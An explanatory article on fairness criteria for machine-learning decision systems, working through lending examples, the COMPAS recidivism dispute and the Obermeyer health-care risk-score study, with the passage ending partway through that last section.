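# Fairness in deployed machine-learning systems: why one metric is not enough

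## What a fairness criterion measures

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether automated predictions treat people justly, and of what to do when they do not. Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use models that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Those past cases often reflect prejudice, and a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong far more often for one group than for another. Researchers measure the results of these models because deleting race or sex from the data seldom helps much. Postcode, job history and shopping habits together reveal most of the same information.

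A fairness criterion is a condition that a system must meet to count as fair, such as equal error rates in two groups. A fairness metric is a number that measures how far a system departs from that condition. The groups are usually protected groups. Members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as race or sex, and discrimination law forbids treating them unfavourably because of it.

Dozens of fairness criteria exist. Specialists in educational testing developed early versions in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists rediscovered many of them decades later. The mathematics is mostly simple division, but people disagree about which quantities to divide. Narayanan (2018), in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, traced the large number of definitions to the shifting social meaning of fairness.

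### From a score to a decision

In most of these systems, a model uses facts about a person to produce a score, often an estimate of how likely some outcome is. The organisation then sets a cutoff. People who reach it get one decision and everyone else gets the other. The right cutoff depends on which mistake is worse. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one will set a high cutoff, because lowering it would let in more people who don't repay as well as more who do.

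Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan without missing a payment. Its model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves everyone with 40 or more. Once the outcomes come in, each applicant belongs in one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. A true positive is someone whom the lender approved and who repays. A false positive also got a loan but misses payments. A false negative would have repaid, but the lender refused, and a true negative is a refused applicant who would indeed have missed payments. (A real lender never learns what its refused applicants would have done, which is one reason why real audits are harder than this arithmetic.)

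In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome is actually true, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repays, approved (true positive) | 400 | 160 |
| Repays, refused (false negative) | 100 | 40 |
| Misses payments, approved (false positive) | 100 | 160 |
| Misses payments, refused (true negative) | 400 | 640 |

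The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects. The lender approves 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 320 of 1,000 in group B, so the selection rates are 50% and 32%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group, often the one with the highest rate. For group B it is 0.32 ÷ 0.50, or 0.64.

The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among people who repay. It is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). The false positive rate is the lender's approval rate among people who miss payments. It is 20% in both groups (100 of 500 in group A and 160 of 800 in group B).

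The positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who repay their loans. It is 80% in group A (400 of 500) and 50% in group B (160 of 320). One minus this value is the false discovery rate, which is 20% in group A and 50% in group B.

So the same 2,000 decisions have equal error rates across the groups but unequal selection rates and positive predictive values. These rates have different denominators, so when the groups' base rates differ, equality on one measure need not mean equality on the others.

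### Three complaints, three families

Most group criteria belong to one of three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. In what follows, D is the decision (1 if approved), Y is the outcome (1 if repaid) and G is the group.

Independence is the condition that the decision has no statistical connection with group membership. For a yes-or-no decision it amounts to demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates:

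P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The lender fails this criterion, with 50% for one group and 32% for the other. The corresponding complaint, "people like us get fewer loans", is most likely to come from someone who speaks for a whole group, for example at a civil-rights organisation. The calculation doesn't require a record of who repaid. That makes it useful where the true outcome is missing or untrustworthy, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*.

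It is also the main weakness of demographic parity. A flawless model would fail the criterion here, since it would approve 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Grazioso and colleagues give a medical example, in which a clinician has no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis in men and women for an illness that is more common in one sex. A lender can also meet the criterion in bad faith. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists, among the abuses to be prevented, doing business with the wrong members of a group, possibly to prove a point. If the lender chose carefully in group A and picked 500 people at random in group B, about 400 of them would miss payments, and the lender could then cite their record as a reason to distrust group B.

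Separation compares only people with the same outcome. Among those who repay, and again among those who do not, the decision must have no connection with the group. For a yes-or-no decision this is equalized odds, the requirement that true positive and false positive rates both match:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

A lender satisfies equalized odds if its true positive rates and false positive rates are each equal across groups. Equal opportunity, a looser version, requires only equal true positive rates. Both criteria address the complaint of an applicant who would have repaid but was refused, and whose group is wrongly refused more often than others. A model that makes no errors always satisfies both, which many people find more sensible than demographic parity, which the same model fails when groups repay at different rates.

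Error-rate comparisons depend on how accurately outcomes are recorded. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) describes a city that estimates crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, and a clean record shows only that a person was not arrested. A model can have equal error rates when measured against these records and still reproduce all of the patrols' bias.

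Sufficiency turns the comparison round, to people who received the same prediction. Among them, the outcome must have no connection with the group. Applied to approvals, this gives predictive parity, or equal positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

The lender fails this criterion because 80% of approved applicants repay in one group and only 50% in the other. The people who object to this are mostly those who have to act on the prediction, such as a loan officer who finds that approval is a much less reliable sign of repayment in one group. Applicants can object too. If the approved members of one group repaid noticeably more often than other approved applicants, they might well suspect that the lender had held them to a higher standard.

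The same idea applied to the score gives calibration within groups. Among people with a given score, the outcome must occur at the rate the score predicts, whatever their group. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a predicted risk of 15%, which must correspond to an actual rate of 15% in each group, not 17% in one and 13% in the other. Ordinary training often produces roughly calibrated scores if group membership can be determined from the model's data, so requiring calibration alone may change little about how a system behaves.

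Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose all 500 approved people in group A have a score of 80, and 400 of them repay. In group B, 80 approved people have a score of 80, of whom 64 repay, and another 240 have a score of 40, just above the cutoff, of whom 96 repay. The scores match the repayment rates in both groups, so the model is calibrated. It lacks predictive parity because 80% of approved people repay in group A but only 50% do in group B, where most of those approved have the lower score.

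The lender could meet a different criterion by lowering the cutoff for group B alone until 500 people clear it, or by raising the cutoff to 80 for everyone, which changes nothing in group A.

| | Group A | Group B, cutoff 40 | Group B, lower cutoff | Group B, cutoff 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 320 | 500 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 50% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 90% | 32% |
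| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 36% | 80% |
| Impact ratio (against group A) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The cutoff of 40 satisfies equalized odds, the lower cutoff satisfies demographic parity, and the cutoff of 80 satisfies predictive parity. No cutoff satisfies two of these criteria, and an imperfect model generally cannot when base rates differ. The cutoffs also harm different people. The lower cutoff adds 180 loans in group B, and borrowers repay 20 of them. The cutoff of 80 makes approvals equally reliable across groups by refusing 96 people in group B whom the lender used to approve and who would have repaid.

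Choosing among these criteria means deciding whose concerns come first. Grazioso and colleagues observe that independence and separation take the viewpoint of the person being assessed, while sufficiency takes that of the decision maker. The law does not always settle the choice, since they note that neither the European Union's data-protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* suggests using the metrics as diagnostic tests that can expose gross unfairness, though a good result on one of them does not certify a system as fair.

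### When being selected is the harm

A loan is something applicants want. A fraud investigation is not, and the same table reads very differently if selection means an investigation.

Suppose the 2,000 people are claiming a welfare benefit. The outcome is now a serious error in the claim, and an investigator visits the people the system selects. Group B's impact ratio of 0.64 no longer indicates a disadvantage for the group, because its members face fewer visits. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation of corrected models in eight domains, makes the general point that whether a high or a low ratio is adverse depends on the outcome.

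The error that most directly harms the person being assessed also depends on the application. In lending, it is the false negative, the refusal of someone who would have repaid, so the true positive rate deserves the closest look. A false positive mainly costs the lender money, although a loan that someone cannot repay also harms the borrower. In a fraud check, a false negative is a fraud that the agency misses, while a false positive subjects an honest claimant to an investigation, so the rate to watch is the false positive rate.

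Demographic parity can then do harm. In the lending case, the lower cutoff gave group B more loans. In the fraud check, using a lower cutoff to equalize selection rates sends investigators to 320 of the 800 people in group B whose claims are in order. That is 40% of them, compared with 20% of their counterparts in group A.

"Positive" refers to the outcome a model is built to predict, whether or not that outcome is welcome. Some lenders predict default instead of repayment, so a false positive is a good customer who is turned away. It therefore helps to check which outcome the model predicts before comparing two false positive rates.

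### Fairness between individuals

All the criteria so far compare averages, which can match even when particular people fare badly. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Their definition uses a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, from 0 if they are alike for the task to 1 if they are wholly unlike. The system may make decisions partly by chance, but two people's probabilities of getting an outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have between a 65% and a 75% chance.

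Dwork and colleagues called access to the distances between people one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and imagined that a regulator or a civil-rights organisation might supply them. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with three applicants for two jobs. Someone has to decide whether an applicant with a bachelor's degree and a year's experience is closer to one with a master's degree and the same experience than to the third applicant, and if so by how much. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking experts about a small sample of pairs, which makes the task manageable but cannot guarantee fairness for every pair.

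Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals. Kusner and colleagues define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from group membership changed accordingly. They give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group, even without using race. In a simple linear version of this example, adding race as an input removes the unfairness, because the model can then separate the preference for red cars associated with race from the preference associated with aggressive driving.

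Counterfactual fairness depends on an assumed causal model, because nobody can observe the same driver with a different race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that the analyst must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare. Silva, who helped propose the criterion, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that different causal models can fit the same data but classify different predictions as fair. An opponent of a system can always look for a model under which it fails. This seems a serious limit for an auditor who has only the data, though having to specify a model at least brings disagreements about causes into the open.

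### Differences and ratios

After picking a rate, an auditor still has to compare two values of it, either by subtracting or by dividing, and this choice can reverse the verdict.

Suppose one bank approves 70% of group A and 58% of group B for an ordinary account, while another offers a rare premium card to 4% of group A and 2% of group B. The first bank has the larger difference in selection rates, 12 percentage points against 2, but the second has the worse impact ratio, 0.50 against 0.83. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, while stressing that this is a research convention with no legal force. The first bank fails that test and the second passes. Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that sets a minimum ratio of 0.8, the first would pass and the second would fail.

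Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* for comparing groups' error rates by their ratio rather than their difference. Error rates of 51% and 50% differ by one percentage point, and so do error rates of 2% and 1%, but in the second case one group bears twice the risk of the other. The difference can also shrink while a group becomes worse off relative to another. If a new model cuts one group's error rate from 20% to 8% and another's from 10% to 2%, the difference falls from 10 points to 6, but the ratio rises from 2 to 4.

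*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015), however, recommends against ratios because they grow very fast when positive outcomes are rare and are easy to misread. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) also notes that small shifts in the underlying rates can change a ratio a lot. If the premium card goes to 40 of 1,000 people in group A and 20 of 1,000 in group B, ten more cards for group B would raise its impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.75 but reduce the difference between the rates by only one percentage point. Than partly agrees with the objection. He notes that a large ratio may reflect negligible fluctuations when both rates are close to zero, so his own measure sets a minimum value for the denominator.

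Ratios also depend on whether one counts offers or refusals. The refusal rates for the premium card are 98% for group B and 96% for group A, a ratio of 1.02. For the ordinary account they are 42% and 30%, a ratio of 1.4. Counted this way, the first bank looks worse by ratio as well as by difference. The differences are still 2 points for the card and 12 points for the account.

For a scarce benefit or a rare harm, the ratio probably better reflects what people care about, so long as the raw counts appear beside it. For common outcomes, the difference is more stable and better shows how many people a disparity affects. Comparing a single figure with a fixed limit gives weak evidence when a group is small. In a group of 20, changing two decisions in the same direction moves the selection rate by 10 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara,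 2026) criticises such comparisons because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

An organisation that finds a disparity it cannot defend can correct it at three points. It can change the data before training, for instance by giving some past cases more weight so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. It can change the training by adding a fairness condition to the training objective. Or it can leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs, most simply by setting a separate cutoff for each group.

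## COMPAS: a risk score judged fair by one measure and unfair by another

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, a story about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. Courts in many parts of the United States have used it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer questions about earlier arrests, crime among their friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, and the software turns the answers into a number from 1 to 10. The questionnaire doesn't ask about race. ProPublica's reporters concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that it was not, and the arithmetic was correct on both sides.

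### Two readings of one table

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 pretrial cases, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75%. For most of the analysis, they counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years.

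Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low ones. The reporters had two full years of records for 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher risk (true positive) | 1,369 | 505 |
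| New arrest, low risk (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher risk (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low risk (true negative) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome. Among those with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk rating, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, 28% of black defendants had a low rating, against 48% of white defendants. A higher-risk rating can keep someone in jail, so black defendants were more likely to be harmed by a mistake and white defendants were more likely to benefit from one. The pattern remained when the reporters counted only "high" scores, with false positive rates of 16% for black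 defendants and 5% for white defendants.

Northpointe compared people with the same rating. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, which is close to predictive parity. Other researchers responded to ProPublica by checking calibration across the whole range of scores. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in these data. A judge could therefore give a rating about the same weight regardless of the defendant's race.

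A high risk rating was less accurate for women than for men. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe had defended the score on race by comparing reoffending rates among people rated high risk, and the same comparison counts against the score on sex. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

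The counts are more useful as a worked example than as a source of exact rates for the county, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing error in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that an equation links the two findings. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

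True positives = TPR × pN

False positives = FPR × (1 − p)N

Among people rated higher risk, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two expressions above into that ratio gives:

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Nothing here depends on how anyone made the predictions. It is bookkeeping, and it applies equally to a judge's hunches.

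The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of a new arrest, which in ProPublica's data are 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.63 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, because the higher true positive rate for black defendants widened the gap more than their slightly higher positive predictive value narrowed it. The disparity ProPublica found was real, but the near-equal positive predictive values Northpointe found made some such disparity unavoidable.

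Northpointe could have closed the false positive gap while keeping predictive parity, but Chouldechova calculated that the false negative rate for black defendants would have had to rise to around 70%. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS would then have given a low rating to roughly 1,300 of the 1,901 black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 532. In some cases, Chouldechova would rather give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

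She also worked out how the difference in false positive rates could affect sentencing under a rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated higher risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people with no new arrest, the average penalties for black and white defendants would differ by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months more on average.

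Criminal history doesn't fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black people as for white people. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's relation concerns yes-or-no ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

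- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

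The proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, the scores in that group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Twenty people with a score of 0.3, for instance, contribute 6 points and 6 outcomes. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Per member of the group, the total is:

(1 − p)x + py = p

which is the same as:

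x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x, the average score of people without a new arrest, and y, the average score of people with one, to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, the odds p/(1 − p) differ too, so the same y produces a different x in each group unless y = 1 and x = 0, where every score is certain and correct. At the COMPAS base rates, if people with a new arrest had an average score of 0.6 in both groups, the average for those without one would have to be 0.42 among black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants.

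Neither exception helps much. Nobody predicts crime perfectly, and equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that meets them by assigning everyone the same number, which can't tell people apart. They also proved that as the permitted departures from the three conditions shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

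### Adding up the disparities

The theorem shows that some disparity must remain, but not how much. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation for the amount.

It applies to any score that is globally calibrated, meaning that when all groups are pooled, people with a given score have the outcome at the stated rate. Such a score can still understate risk for one group and overstate it for another. Let Y be 1 for a person with a new arrest and 0 otherwise, let G be 1 for a black defendant and 0 for a white one, and let Z be the score.

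The derivation starts from the covariance of Y and G, a measure of how strongly the outcome goes together with group membership. Some of this association remains even among people with the same score. That remainder is the miscalibration between groups, C. For a globally calibrated score, the rest equals the covariance of the score and the group:

Cov(Y, G) = C + Cov(Z, G)

Elzayn and Goldin then split the association between score and group in a similar way. Part of it remains among people with the same outcome, and this is the error imbalance, B. The rest arises because the groups have different outcomes and the score partly tracks those outcomes. Let D be the share of black defendants among people with a new arrest, minus their share among people without one. For a yes-or-no outcome:

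Cov(Z, G) = B + Var(Z) × D

The covariance on the left of the first equation is also a multiple of D:

Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × D

Combining the three lines gives B + C = [Var(Y) − Var(Z)] × D. For a globally calibrated score, the bracket equals the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome of 0 or 1. The identity is therefore:

B + C = MSE × D

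Both B and C are weighted sums of gaps between the groups. A gap gets more weight when it affects many people and both groups are well represented among them. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. The population fixes D, so only a change in accuracy can alter the budget. If every gap is zero, either the error or D must be zero, which restates the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

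For yes-or-no ratings, Elzayn and Goldin treat each rating as a score equal to the actual rate among the people who received it. In ProPublica's counts, with black and white defendants pooled, 61.9% of people rated higher risk had a new arrest, as did 31.8% of those rated low risk. Using those two rates as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.226. Black defendants made up 66.3% of people with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, so D is 0.116. Multiplying the mean squared error by D gives 0.0263.

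The gaps on the left-hand side add up to the same total. One is the gap in the false omission rate, the share of people rated low risk who were arrested again. This rate was 35% for black defendants and 29% for white defendants.

| Measure | Gap (black minus white) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.197 | 0.031 | 0.0062 |
| False positive rate | 0.214 | 0.040 | 0.0085 |
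| Positive predictive value | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| False omission rate | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The error rates account for about 0.015 and the predictive values for about 0.012. Most of the 0.012 comes from people rated low risk, whom predictive parity does not cover. The error rates put black defendants at a disadvantage, while the predictive values arguably disadvantage white defendants, because they had fewer new arrests than black defendants with the same rating.

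If Northpointe had made the predictive values exactly equal for both ratings without changing this measure of accuracy, error rates would have had to account for the whole 0.026, almost 80% more than they actually did. The budget was also nearly as large as it could be. Giving every defendant a score of 47%, which would not help a judge distinguish between them, would produce a budget of 0.029, and the COMPAS ratings reduced that by only about a tenth.

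### Correcting models trained on the COMPAS data

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity by training new models on ProPublica's data to predict new arrests without using race. They gave the models more and more information about each defendant. As accuracy improved, the sum of the disparities fell roughly in line with the identity, although the mix of error imbalance and miscalibration kept changing.

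Elzayn and Goldin then tried published correction methods from two software libraries, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of disparity tended to increase another and make predictions less accurate, so the total grew. They also trained a model with a penalty for error imbalance. As they gradually raised the penalty, the imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total grew. When they penalised only the imbalance among people with a new arrest, the imbalance among people without one moved in the opposite direction until it changed sign.

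This is good evidence against judging a correction by the metric it targets, but weaker evidence about harm. B and C are signed sums, so gaps in opposite directions cancel, and the total can be zero even when disparities are large. Elzayn and Goldin also assume global calibration, which can fail when a model is applied to a new population, and they consider only one characteristic with two groups.

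The link between accuracy and the total also depends on the outcome being yes-or-no. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether each person is in the lower or upper half, so it predicts 0.25 or 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction, even though the model is imperfect and the groups have different average outcomes.

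### How close is close enough?

An organisation may not need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values may differ between groups by a small margin. They counted the arithmetically possible combinations of these measures, in steps of one percentage point, across many pairs of base rates. With no margin, they found 3,640, all for groups with equal base rates. With a margin of 10 points, they found 199,314. A margin of 5 points still allowed many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

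Although the COMPAS base rates are 12 points apart, Chouldechova's relation allows a rating that keeps all three gaps within 5 points. For example, it could have a positive predictive value of 64% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, with true positive rates of 45% and 50%. The false positive rates would then be about 27% and 23%. But this rating would identify only about 855 of the black defendants with a new arrest, compared with COMPAS's 1,369. A 5-point gap in false positive rates would also still affect about 90 of the 1,795 black defendants without a new arrest.

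Bell and colleagues also searched for solutions in five real datasets, using an optimisation program that was given everyone's true outcome. The program had to select a fixed share of the people, with 30% of the selections wrong, while keeping the three gaps within the margin. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where rural and urban pupils had base rates of 40% and 28%, it found solutions for selections of 5% to 90% of pupils. For the Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates were 11% for boys and 4% for girls, it found none for any selection size. The second pair of base rates is closer in percentage points, but its odds differ by a much larger factor, and Chouldechova's relation depends on the odds.

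These results weaken the claim that an organisation must always pick one criterion and abandon the rest. They don't show that a usable model exists, because the program used people's known outcomes to select them. A real model has to make a similar selection using only what a court knows when it decides. Protecting more groups makes this harder, because the largest difference in base rates among black women, black men, white women and white men is at least as large as the difference between black and white people overall, and usually larger.

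### What a gap in error rates can prove

Another reply is that unequal error rates may not be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) traces error rates to the risk distribution, which is how estimated risks are spread within a group. Once a cutoff is set, that distribution determines the share of people above it and all the error rates. Even when risk estimates are perfectly accurate and two groups face the same cutoff, their false positive rates can differ because more people in one group have risks above the cutoff.

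Unequal error rates can result from discrimination or from a difference in risk between groups, and it is hard to tell which from the rates alone. This is the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether a judge holds two groups to different standards, one would compare the marginal cases, the least risky people the judge detains in each group. Error rates also include everyone far from that threshold. ProPublica's own charts showed white defendants concentrated at the low scores and black defendants spread evenly from 1 to 10, so one would expect a single cutoff to produce unequal error rates.

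In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Hedden (2021) extended the argument with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads and is randomly sent to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Nobody could make a better prediction, and the algorithm does not use room assignments. Hedden assumes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels state.

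| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, although the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers are not necessary for fairness. His argument does not rule out the eleventh, calibration within groups. The rooms also illustrate how gaps cancel in Elzayn and Goldin's identity. The average score is higher in room A among people whose coins land heads and higher in room B among people whose coins land tails, and the two differences add up to zero.

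Hedden draws a limited conclusion from this. Race, unlike room assignment, affects people's lives and the data a model uses about them. He accepts that a gap in error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair. He adds that if a fair prediction leads to unjust results, the best remedy may be to change bail policy or social conditions rather than the prediction.

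A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria he rejects are not necessary for every system. But it maintains that his argument does not cover most automated decision-making in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some common systems. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

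Hedden seems right that a gap in error rates does not by itself show that an algorithm is unfair. But his example works because each coin is visibly labelled with the right number, and defendants have no such label. Calibration is a weak substitute for one. A score that gave every black defendant in ProPublica's data 51% and every white defendant 39% would be calibrated within both groups, yet with a cutoff of 50% it would rate every black defendant higher risk and no white defendant. Hedden could object that fairness may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership. But he is inclined to drop that requirement if it conflicts with calibration and no better information is available, and this is much easier to accept when the groups are people in different rooms, as in his example, than when they are races.

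### Arrests are not offences

Both sides of the dispute tested COMPAS against new arrests, which are an unreliable record of crime, as Kusner and colleagues' example of police patrols illustrates. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. She warns that if police catch people from one group more often than people from another, any comparison of error rates or predictive values may be misleading.

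The distortion can be large. In an invented example, 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit an offence, and a model flags exactly those 400. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in the first group and 40% in the second. An auditor who relies on arrests will find base rates of 24% and 16%, false positive rates of 21% and 29%, and positive predictive values of 60% and 40%. The model appears to fail equalized odds and predictive parity, though it made no mistakes and both groups offended at the same rate. The group with more arrests also appears to have the lower false positive rate. ProPublica's data contain no count of undetected offences, so they cannot be used to measure this distortion in Broward County.

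## Health-care risk scores: fair predictions of the wrong quantity

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Unlike anyone studying COMPAS, the researchers had records of both the outcome the software predicted, which was spending, and the one its users cared about, which was health. The software predicted spending about equally well for black and white patients, but black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

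### How the score selected patients

Care-management programmes give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so they generally assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. By industry estimates, the risk scores used to identify these patients cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

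Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the records of primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital scored patients every year, so the data covered 11,929 patient-years for black patients and 88,080 for white patients.

The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It asked primary-care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

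### Why a fairness check would have passed

At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore roughly calibrated by race, and calibration was also the main defence of COMPAS.

Black patients were sicker than white patients on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. They accounted for 11.9% of patient-years but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. An auditor who knew only this impact ratio, and not the difference in health, might have concluded that the score favoured black patients.

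Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Medical tests showed that, at a given score, black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier research that the gap in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

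The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. They cite a randomised trial in which black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a black doctor.

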